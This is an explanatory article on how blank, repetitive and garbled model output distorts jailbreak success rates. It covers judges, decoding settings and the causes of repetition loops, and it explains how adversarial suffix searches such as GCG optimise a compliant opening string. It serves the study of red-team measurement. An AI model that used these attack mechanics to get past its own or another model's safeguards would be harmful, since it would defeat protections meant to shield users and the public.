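# Blank, Repetitive and Garbled Output as a Source of Error in Jailbreak Robustness Results

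## How a jailbreak test turns model output into a success rate

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful content, such as malware or weapons instructions, and researchers test this training by attacking the model and counting how often the attack works. They usually report one percentage, the attack success rate, and use it to compare models, attacks and defences. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of probing a model for harmful behaviour, and found the rate in 66 of them.

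Attacks and defences sometimes cause a model to produce degenerate output, which is neither an answer nor a refusal. The output may be blank, repeat one phrase, or consist of unrelated fragments. Depending on the test procedure, it may count as a successful attack, count as a successful defence, or not count at all.

### From request to response

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse the placeholder request "Explain how to open the blue box". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a jailbreak test in a form that fits most studies. The tester starts with a set of base requests, including this one. An attack may then transform the request by wrapping it in a fictional scene, translating it, or appending an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that often looks like nonsense to a human reader. The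 search typically tries to make the model likely to produce a target string, the opening words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is how to open the blue box". Some attacks leave the request alone and change only the settings used to generate the response.

The model receives the altered request as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and a decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. The model adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process until it produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches the tester's length limit.

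This procedure does not guarantee coherent output. Each token depends on those before it, so a strange input or a poorly chosen early token can affect everything that follows. If the model generates the end-of-sequence token first, the response is empty.

Decoding and response length are therefore part of the measurement, and two benchmarks tried to standardise them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) used greedy decoding with 512 tokens per response. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) also used greedy decoding, with a default of 150 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with the word-matching judges of earlier work, the choice of length could change the success rate by up to 30%.

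### From response to rate

A judge then receives the response, usually with the original request, and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for anything else. Chao and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding a prompt for which the judge returns "true". By that definition, any response that the judge marks "true" is a jailbreak, regardless of how a human reader would classify it.

Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 judged responses with a named classifier, 35 with a language model given written instructions, 14 with a list of refusal phrases and 13 with human annotators, often in combination. Some judges count any non-refusal as a success, while others count only text that could plausibly cause harm, and 23 of the papers do not define harmfulness.

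The arithmetic is simple for a test with N prompts and one response to each. In the notation used here, Mazeika and colleagues' formula becomes

ASR = [J(r₁) + J(r₂) + … + J(r_N)] / N

where rᵢ is the response to prompt i and J(rᵢ) is the judge's 1 or 0. If the blue box is one of 100 requests and the judge accepts 12 of the 100 responses, the attack success rate is 12%.

In that test the share of requests and the share of responses are the same number. They part company when the tester samples K responses to each of n requests:

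Rate over requests = (requests with at least one response labelled 1) / n

Rate over responses = (responses labelled 1) / (n × K)

Papers use "attack success rate" for both the fraction of responses that succeed and the fraction of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the request-level rate as "a fraction of goals, not of individual responses". This rate rises with the number of attempts even if the model is no weaker. When each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues object for this reason to a 2023 comparison that reported 89% for one attack, using 392 responses per request, and 31% for another, using one response per request.

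The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose 2% of a model's responses are degenerate, the judge labels each of them a success, and all the model's coherent responses are refusals. The success rate over responses is then 2%. With 100 independent responses per request, the success rate over requests is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, all of it from the judge's mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, and collected 100 sampled responses to each. Checking the responses against a list of refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 50%. A request counted as a success if any one of its responses did, so as few as 50 of the 5,000 responses could have produced the 100%. The examples that the researchers inspected included incoherent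 text containing words from the request. They did not measure how much of the gap such text explains, but an informal reading found a real success for about 42% of the requests. So the model did have a weakness, but the phrase list made the success rate look roughly twice as high as it was.

### What counts as degenerate output

Degenerate output is model text that is blank, repetitive or garbled, so that it neither answers nor refuses the request. A blank response has no visible text because the model stopped at once or produced only spaces or special tokens. A repetitive response contains a repetition loop, in which the same token, phrase or passage recurs, often until the length limit. Garbled text doesn't loop but has no recoverable meaning. The table shows invented replies to the blue-box request and the label each would get from a crude judge that counts every response without a refusal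 phrase as a success.

| Kind of response | Invented reply | Degenerate? | Crude judge's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | No | Failure |
| Compliance | "Press the left latch, then lift the lid." | No | Success |
| Blank | (no text) | Yes | Success, unless the judge sets a minimum length |
| Repetitive | "Sure, the box the box the box the box the box" | Yes | Success |
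| Garbled | "latch ;; verdant 7) unto lid-of }} copper whereas" | Yes | Success |
| Fluent but irrelevant | "Blue is a popular colour for kitchen walls." | No | Success |
| Fluent but wrong | "Sing to the box for an hour and the lid will melt." | No | Success |

The last two rows cover a different kind of failure, in which the model can still write readable text but misses the point or gets the facts wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found a clear example of irrelevance when they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. Of 50 final responses from the model Vicuna, 31 simply translated the request back into English, which is readable but gives no help with the request.

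*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides responses more finely than most, into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. It has no category for degenerate text, so a blank or looping response would presumably be labelled "irrelevant", along with fluent prose about some other subject. This doesn't affect the success rate, since neither is a success, but it loses information about the model, because a fluent digression suggests that the model misread the request, while a loop suggests that generation itself broke down.

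A response that gives three working steps and then repeats the third endlessly is not degenerate, because it answered the request before it began to loop. Being cut off mid-sentence by the length limit does not alone make a response degenerate either.

### Three outcomes and two labels

According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, most existing benchmarks fold refusal into a two-way judgment of safe or unsafe. It describes this as a problem for mixed responses, which open with a disclaimer and then help anyway. Degenerate output fits the two labels even less well, since a blank response has none of the harmful or safe content that can be weighed in a mixed one.

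Wan and colleagues distinguish between judging whether the model did what the request asked and judging whether its output could cause harm. Degenerate output does not fulfill the request and could not cause harm, but a judge that checks only for refusals finds none and records a successful attack.

Two word-matching procedures classify blank replies differently, which shows how arbitrary the result can be. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a refusal screen with the rule "Empty outputs are non-refusal", but cautions that passing the screen does not establish harmful compliance. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a jailbreak only if it has at least ten characters after surrounding spaces are removed, so it groups blank replies with refusals. The ten-character minimum doesn't filter out most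 looping or garbled text, which is usually longer.

A third label is the obvious remedy. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one while testing whether small open models became safer after training on a stronger model's refusals. The judge, GPT-4o, could label each response safe, unsafe or invalid. "Invalid" is broader than degenerate output because it covers irrelevant replies and signs that the model did not understand, as well as text that does not form a natural sentence.

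The Swahili results for Llama-3-8B show how much the success rate can depend on the extra "invalid" label. The judge marked 88 responses safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid. Zhang and colleagues divide unsafe responses by all prompts, for a success rate of about 41%. If a two-way judge had labelled every invalid response unsafe, the rate would have been about 72%. Excluding the invalid responses gives 59%. In English, where the judge found no invalid responses, the three methods agree.

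Counting degenerate output as harmful inflates the attack success rate and makes an attack that only breaks the model look like one that extracts forbidden help. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which a trained classifier counted responses containing only unknown-word or end-of-sequence tokens as successes until the researchers filtered them out.

Counting degenerate output as safe can hide a broken model. Zhang and colleagues ran the same training on Llama-3-8B four times. In three of the runs, the unsafe share fell slightly, from 12.5% to about 12%, which on its own looks like a small gain in safety. But the safe share also fell, from 77% to between 71% and 72%. The main change was in the remaining, invalid share, which grew from about 10% to 16% or 17%, and the unsafe share alone would not have shown it. In the fourth run, safe and unsafe answers both became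 more common.

The same error can hide a weakness. Before training, another of the models, Qwen3-8B, gave invalid responses to 87% of the Swahili prompts, so few responses could count as unsafe. After training, it wrote more coherently, the invalid share dropped by roughly 10%, and the unsafe share rose correspondingly. The unsafe share had been low before training more because the model's Swahili was poor than because it refused the prompts.

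Some researchers use a rule to exclude degenerate responses from the success count. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, do not count a response as a success if it is, for instance, a single repeated token. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, sample 20 responses to each prompt and compute the non-refusal rate over only the coherent ones. This excludes incoherent responses from the denominator as well as the numerator, so the rate is undefined when no response is coherent, as happened with one model on one of their 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

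## Why language models repeat themselves, produce nonsense or stop at once

Language models also produce degenerate output in response to ordinary prompts. Some of the blank, looping or garbled output in a jailbreak test may therefore come from the model and its decoding settings, and would have appeared without the attack. Loops are most common when the decoding rule favours the most probable tokens, and garbled text is most common when the rule allows very improbable ones. Whether a response is blank depends on how probable the end-of-sequence token is at the first step.

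### How a decoding rule picks a token

At each step a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(u_v / T) / Σ_w exp(u_w / T)

Here u_v is the logit of token v, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on T and the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7 times as probable at T = 1 and about 55 times as probable at T = 0.5, so a lower temperature shifts probability towards tokens with higher logits.

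Suppose a model answering the blue-box request has written "Press the left". Its probabilities for the next token are 50% for "latch", 25% for "button", 15% for "side", 8% for "handle" and 2% for "verdant". Greedy decoding picks "latch" every time. Pure sampling draws from all five, so it picks "verdant" once in 50 tries on average. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so with k = 2 "latch" gets 67% and "button" 33%. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8 it keeps "latch", "button" and "side". The size of this set changes from step to step, and it shrinks to a single token when that token's probability is at least p.

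Beam search keeps several partial answers. At each step, it extends each one by one token and retains the extensions with the highest total probability. With a width of 1, meaning that it keeps only one partial answer, it is the same as greedy decoding. With greater widths, it comes closer to finding the most probable whole answer.

Many systems also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount however often the token has appeared, while a frequency penalty subtracts more each time it appears. A multiplicative penalty divides positive logits by a constant and multiplies negative ones by it.

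### What the most probable text looks like

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that the most probable text was not the best text for GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from that year. They gave the model the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row.

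| Source of text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, with 1 meaning fully predictable. Human writing scored about 12, because people regularly choose words that the model rates as fairly unlikely. Greedy decoding and beam search almost never choose such words, so their text was far more predictable than human writing. Text from pure sampling was too unpredictable. It hardly ever looped, but it drifted into nonsense and invented words such as "umidauda", so a low repetition rate does not guarantee readable text.

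Beam search looks better than greedy decoding in the table, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute the improvement from wider beams largely to shorter output. GPT-2 Large stopped generating text immediately on a well-known prompt about unicorns once the beam width reached 64.

These rates come from a small, old model without chat training, so a current chatbot is unlikely to loop in 74% of its answers. But HarmBench and JailbreakBench also use greedy decoding as their standard, so their results come from the setting in which loops are most likely.

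### How a repetition loop sustains itself

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model a sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off.

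The effect appeared even in strings of randomly chosen tokens, so the sentence does not have to make sense. Ordinary sentences started out more probable, and their probability rose faster and soon reached high values. This helps explain why greedy decoding, which produces highly probable sentences, loops so often.

A small change in the probability of continuing has a large effect on the length of a loop. If a loop continues with the same probability r after each cycle, the chance of at least m further cycles is r^m, and the average number of further cycles is

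r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

This gives 9 further cycles at r = 0.9 and 99 at r = 0.99. If the repeated phrase is ten tokens long, 99 cycles take 990 tokens, well past HarmBench's 512-token limit. In a real loop, r tends to rise as the copies accumulate, so a calculation based on its starting value will usually underestimate the number of cycles.

Lowering the temperature makes a loop more likely to continue. Suppose the token that continues the loop leads its only alternative by 2 logits at every step. The softmax formula gives that token a probability of 88.1% at temperature 1 and 98.2% at temperature 0.5. The chance that the loop continues for 20 tokens is 0.881^20, or about 8%, at temperature 1, 0.982^20, or about 70%, at temperature 0.5, and 100% under greedy decoding.

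A couple of tokens can determine whether a loop starts. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 continuations with a Llama model and located the point at which each repetitive one began to loop. They replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates and let generation continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. The replacement tokens were also highly probable, so in most of these cases the model had come close to generating a reasonable continuation that didn't loop.

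Lee and colleagues also tested pruned models, which have had parts of the network removed so that they need less computing power. Pruning raised the repetitive share to between 12% and 15% under sampling and to about 63% under greedy decoding, even after further training to repair the damage. They warn that this can happen while standard accuracy scores hardly change. Two tests of nominally the same model can therefore have different degenerate shares if one uses a compressed copy.

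Once a model is looping, it usually continues to the length limit. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) reports this in small models that transcribe scanned documents. The model never generates the end-of-sequence token inside the loop, so only the operator's limit stops the output.

### How improbable tokens garble a text

A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Each of these has a tiny probability, but together they can make up a noticeable share of the total. If that share is 2% at every step, a 200-token response has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of containing at least one such token, and the average response will contain four. Cutting the share to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 18%.

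One stray word does not make a response degenerate, and the model often recovers from it. But according to Holtzman and colleagues, a few stray tokens can create a context that makes it hard for the model to return to normal text. The calculation therefore shows how often garbling could start, which is more often than responses actually become garbled.

High temperatures make nonsense much more likely. If one sensible token has a logit 8 higher than each of 100 senseless tokens, the senseless tokens together have about 3% of the probability at temperature 1 and about 65% at temperature 2.

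Top-k and top-p sampling prevent most of this nonsense by discarding improbable tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that dropping every token below a probability threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur at that point in the kind of text the model learned from. The guarantee applies to each token separately, so a series of possible tokens can still be nonsense. Discarding too many tokens also brings back the loops. In Holtzman and colleagues' results, adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k sampling raised the repetition rate from 0.78% to 8.86%.

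### Why the most probable answer can be blank

The chance of a blank response depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding produces one only if the end-of-sequence token is the most probable first token. Pure sampling produces one with the same probability that the model assigns to that token in first position. Beam search can produce one even when other first tokens are more probable, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses.

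Suppose the end-of-sequence token has a 1% probability at the first step, and the other 99% is divided equally among 1,000 good answers. Each good answer then has a probability of about 0.1%, so the blank response is about ten times as probable as any one of them. Sampling would still produce the blank response only about once in 100 attempts.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a bad output can be the most probable one even for a perfectly trained model. They imagine a training set in which a fraction of the answers have been replaced with one of ten bad outputs. If a request has 20 good answers, a bad output becomes the most probable one only when that fraction exceeds a third. If it has 2^100 good answers, as a request for a scientific abstract might, a fraction of about 8 × 10^−30 is enough. Open-ended requests are the most exposed because the probability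 is spread across so many good answers.

Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the single most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model without instruction training, that response was blank for 70.7% of them. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model with instruction training. When LLaMA-7B's most probable response was not blank, the instruction was usually a factual question with one answer. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that when the researchers blocked blank responses, 17.2% of LLaMA-7B's most probable outputs were "\end{code}", a scrap of typesetting markup.

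These percentages come from an exhaustive search for the most probable answer, which is far too slow for everyday use. Greedy decoding and sampling return blanks much less often, so a high blank rate in a jailbreak test suggests that something has made the end-of-sequence token unusually probable at the first step.

Yoshida and colleagues also describe the reverse case. If every word in a set of 100-word stories has a 10% chance of being misspelt, a model that learns the set perfectly will average ten misspellings per sampled story, although the most probable story has none. Searching for probable text therefore makes scattered errors less likely but loops and blanks more likely, and sampling does the opposite.

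### Where the tendency to repeat comes from

The experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that repetition makes further repetition more likely, but does not explain why. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training text, the training objective and particular parts of the network.

**Training text.** Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the documents in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were. They split each dataset into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Their measure was the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one:

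rep-2 = 1 − (number of different two-word sequences) / (total number of two-word sequences)

Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on sets of instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, its output had a rep-2 of 48%. Training on a set with a rep-2 of 5.5% lowered that to 15%, while training on a set with a rep-2 of 10.3% raised it to 54%. The two sets also differed in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

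In a further, more direct experiment, Li and colleagues randomly hid repeated words from the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, during training. The documents stayed the same, but the model had fewer chances to learn from their repetitions, and its output became much less repetitive. This is good evidence that learning from ordinary, harmless repetition contributes to loops. Larger models in the OPT family repeated themselves less, up to about 6.7 billion parameters, but increasing the size beyond that helped little.

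**Training objective.** Standard training rewards a model for predicting the next token and never scores a whole passage, so it doesn't directly discourage loops. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that this was part of the problem, because people avoid stating the obvious and a model trained word by word learns to favour it. Changing the objective helps. Xu and colleagues trained their model to lower the probability of a sentence each time it recurred, which greatly reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting normal text. Cardoso and colleagues trained their transcription models to favour good outputs over degenerate ones, which reduced the share of degenerate outputs by up to 87.6%.

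However, a remedy's success does not show what causes repetition. Li and colleagues argue that several earlier remedies, including changes to the training objective, work because they all penalise repetition in the training data.

**Copying circuits.** Most language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, these heads make B more probable. This helps a model repeat a name correctly or follow examples in a prompt, but in a loop, each new copy gives the heads another match.

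*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that loops begin when induction heads come to outweigh all the other heads. It also cites Mahaut and Franzon, who found two separate mechanisms behind repetition, only one of which is induction. In an experiment summarised in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), researchers removed heads in order, starting with those that contributed least to copying. The model's ability to copy declined almost steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly every head contributes a little to copying.

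The best evidence that attention keeps a loop going comes from an intervention in *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *LoopGuard* found that during loops in long outputs, some attention heads lock on to the most recent, repeated stretch of text. Its system detects this and deletes the repeated stretch from the model's stored record of the conversation. On prompts designed to cause loops, this lowered the share of looping runs by more than 90 percentage points. The system acts only after a loop has begun, so the result is little evidence of what starts one.

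In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four small models and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before and after the repetition began. A small number of neurons became much more active. Switching these off in 100 new texts cut the number that looped by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings.

Switching the same neurons on in normal text caused loops. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began copying what it had written earlier. Switching on randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer. Hiraoka and Inui take this as a sign that general instability inside the network contributes to repetition, and they attribute only about 30% of it to the neurons they identified. If they are right, an attack or defence that disturbs a model's internal activity could cause loops without affecting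 any mechanism specific to repetition.

### An attempt to decide between data and network

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models to see whether the training text alone determines how they repeat. The test starts with two random tokens and repeatedly adds the model's most probable next token, using only the latest two tokens as context. Vera Zúñiga ran it from 96 starting points per model and counted how many runs ended with the model repeating a single token.

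Models of similar size trained on the same text can still differ widely in how often this happens. About 43% of runs ended this way for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, although both are transformers from the same laboratory, trained on the same collection of text. The gap between the two families persisted in larger versions. Larger GPT-Neo models produced the newline token at least as often as several Pythia models did, but they then produced a different token, while the Pythia models kept repeating the newline.

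Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on text from which the developers had removed near-duplicates. The figures were 46% for the original and 43% for the second model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing near-duplicates made the collection smaller, and the second model was trained on much of it more than once.

Something besides the text and the size of the model must affect this measure, and the study doesn't identify it. The test also differs from ordinary use because it has no prompt, and adding nine tokens of context changed the results substantially. Vera Zúñiga states that a comparison of finished models cannot refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training and observed the effect.

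The data and network explanations are compatible, because a model learns its copying circuits from text and uses them to copy when it writes. The evidence for each part of this account is reasonably good, but nobody has yet shown how much of the repetition in a current chat model comes from each source.

### Loops in reasoning models

Instruction training made loops rarer, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

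Pipis and colleagues found that all the models they tested looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Harder problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. Its overall rate was 30%, against 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. A perfect imitation of QwQ-32B would loop no more than the original, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning cause much of the looping.

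They demonstrated one such error with a small model trained to find its way through a simple maze. At a junction with five paths, the training examples took the correct path 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell which path is correct divides the 70% among all five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding chooses it again and again. The trained model behaved much like this. With greedy decoding it solved only 5.5% of the mazes, while guessing a path would have solved 20%.

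When the training examples also explored wrong paths, raising the temperature to 1 let the model solve 72% of the mazes, but its solutions averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a model that had learned the task perfectly. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap that helps the model out of loops without correcting what it failed to learn. They also found that adding pure loops to one in every 1,000 training examples made the probability of going back climb towards 1 as a loop continued. This fits Li and colleagues' account, because it shows that very little repetitive text can produce the self-reinforcing effect.

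How often models loop depends heavily on the task. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to many digits and logical paradoxes. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 62% of them. Two leading closed models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped on about 5% with their reasoning modes on, and on none of the contest mathematics problems in the same study. Strong models had thus become much less prone to looping by then, but some problems could still cause it.

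Duan and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which conflicts with the results of Pipis and colleagues. The 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 both looped on about 30% of the problems. The difference may come from the tasks, since extra capacity probably helps more with contest mathematics than with copying out endless digits.

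They also distinguished loops of digits, which occurred in every kind of model, from loops of whole statements, which were common mainly in reasoning models. Before a statement loop began, the model usually made the same point several times in different words. Such a response becomes unproductive before any text repeats exactly, and there is no sharp boundary between poor reasoning and degenerate output.

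### Sampling settings that lock a loop in

Sampling gives a model a chance to leave a loop, but top-p sampling can make leaving impossible. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call a loop locked when the probability of continuing it is exactly 1. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, this happens once the model gives every token in the loop a probability of at least 90%, because the rule then discards all the alternatives at each step. Loops never lock under pure sampling, because every token keeps some probability.

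The effect of combining temperature with top-p sampling depends on which the software applies first. In the earlier example with a lead of 2 logits, the repeating token had a probability of 98.2% at temperature 0.5, and the loop lasted 20 tokens 70% of the time. If the software then applies top-p sampling at 0.9, it removes the only rival token and the loop continues every time. If it applies top-p first, the repeating token has a probability of only 88.1%, so the rival stays in the set and the loop can still end. Chen and Wang note that two widely used programs, transformers and llama.cpp, apply these steps in opposite orders by default, so the same nominal settings can give different results.

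Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences and short structured lines up to 200 times and calculated which would be locked through the last ten repetitions measured.

| Sampling setting | Locked loops, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 71–100% |
| Top-p 0.9 with a presence penalty of 1.0 | 19–100% |
| Top-p 0.9 with a frequency penalty over the last 64 tokens | 15–99% |
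| Top-p 0.9 with a frequency penalty over the whole text | 0% |

The presence penalty fails to stop loops in most models because it subtracts the same amount however long the loop lasts, while the model's preference for the loop keeps growing. A frequency penalty over the whole text grows with every repetition and eventually exceeds that preference. A frequency penalty over a window of 64 tokens stops growing once the loop fills the window.

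A loop can last to the length limit without being locked. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON, and collected 360 responses from each. With pure sampling at temperature 0.6, no response was locked, but 53 from Qwen and 40 from Llama still looped until they reached the limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, the counts were 59 and 54. At temperature 1, they fell to 24 and 0.

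Loops were also more common when the request called for structured output than when it called for prose. With default settings, they appeared in 21% of Qwen3-4B's structured responses and none of its prose, and in 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's structured responses and 7% of its prose. Qwen3-4B is a reasoning model, and in 38% of the structured runs it reached the limit before it finished reasoning, either because it looped or because it wrote too much. A tester who collects only the final answers would record those runs as blank.

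Stronger penalties stop most loops but can also lower accuracy. DRY, a penalty common in software for running models locally, grows with the length of the passage the model is about to repeat. It removed nearly all the locked loops in the same test, but it restarts its count at characters such as newlines and colons, so it misses many loops in lists and data. It also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by between 2.5 and 14.2 points, because a correct derivation often has to repeat the same expression. A tester who turns on such a penalty to stop loops will change some coherent answers too.

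## How attacks push a model into degenerate output

Models occasionally produce loops or nonsense, and an attack can make such output common. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that transfer from one model to another, notes that attacks frequently produce incoherent text without refusal phrases. This happens partly because many automated attacks search for an input that makes the model begin its answer with particular words, without assessing the rest of the answer.

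### What a suffix search optimises

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known search for adversarial suffixes. It places an arbitrary string after the request, tries replacing single tokens in it, and keeps the replacement that gives the lowest loss. For a request x, a suffix s and a target string y with H tokens, the loss is

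L(s) = −log P(y | x, s) = −[log P(y₁ | x, s) + log P(y₂ | x, s, y₁) + … + log P(y_H | x, s, y₁ … y_(H−1))]

A low loss means the model is likely to begin its answer with the target string. If "Sure, here is how to open the blue box" has ten tokens, and each has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the whole string has a probability of 0.9^10, about 35%, and the loss is about 1.05.

The formula ends at token H, and Zou and colleagues write that the remainder is "left unspecified in the attack objective". They left it open because a request has many acceptable answers, so searching for one particular answer would be too narrow, and because they expected a model that had begun to comply to continue. They repeated the request in the target string because a suffix optimized only to produce the word "Sure" could succeed by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

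The probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that begin with it:

P(y | x, s) = Σ_c P(y followed by c | x, s)

Here c ranges over every possible continuation, including answers, refusals, loops, nonsense and no text at all. Two suffixes might each give the target string a probability of 80%, but after producing that string, the model always explains how to open the box with the first suffix and always repeats "the blue box" until it reaches the length limit with the second. Both suffixes have a loss of 0.22, so the search ranks them equally even though only the first one works.

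### When the target string appears but no answer follows

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a suffix that gave the target string a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model. The model began its response as the attack intended but completed it harmlessly. Geisler and colleagues call the attack's loss inconsistent because lowering it does not necessarily make the attack more successful.

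In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often attacks fail in this way. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the responses by hand. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2, a newer model, rarely refused outright and almost always gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. An incomplete answer might contain only the target string. In one unfaithful answer, the model responded to a request about planting a bomb with gardening advice.

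As the loss fell, refusals became rarer and the other two kinds of failure became more common, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the target string into the start of the model's answer, which guarantees the opening that GCG searches for. Refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than with GCG. A better search for the same opening would therefore have helped little.

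If a model generates the end-of-sequence token straight after the target string, the response is as useless as a blank one, but a judge that looks for a compliant opening may accept it. Zhu and colleagues sorted failures into refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers, so their figures do not show how many responses were loops or garbled text. They suggest that developers may have trained newer models to recover after a compliant opening, which would explain the pattern, but they inferred this from the models' behaviour.

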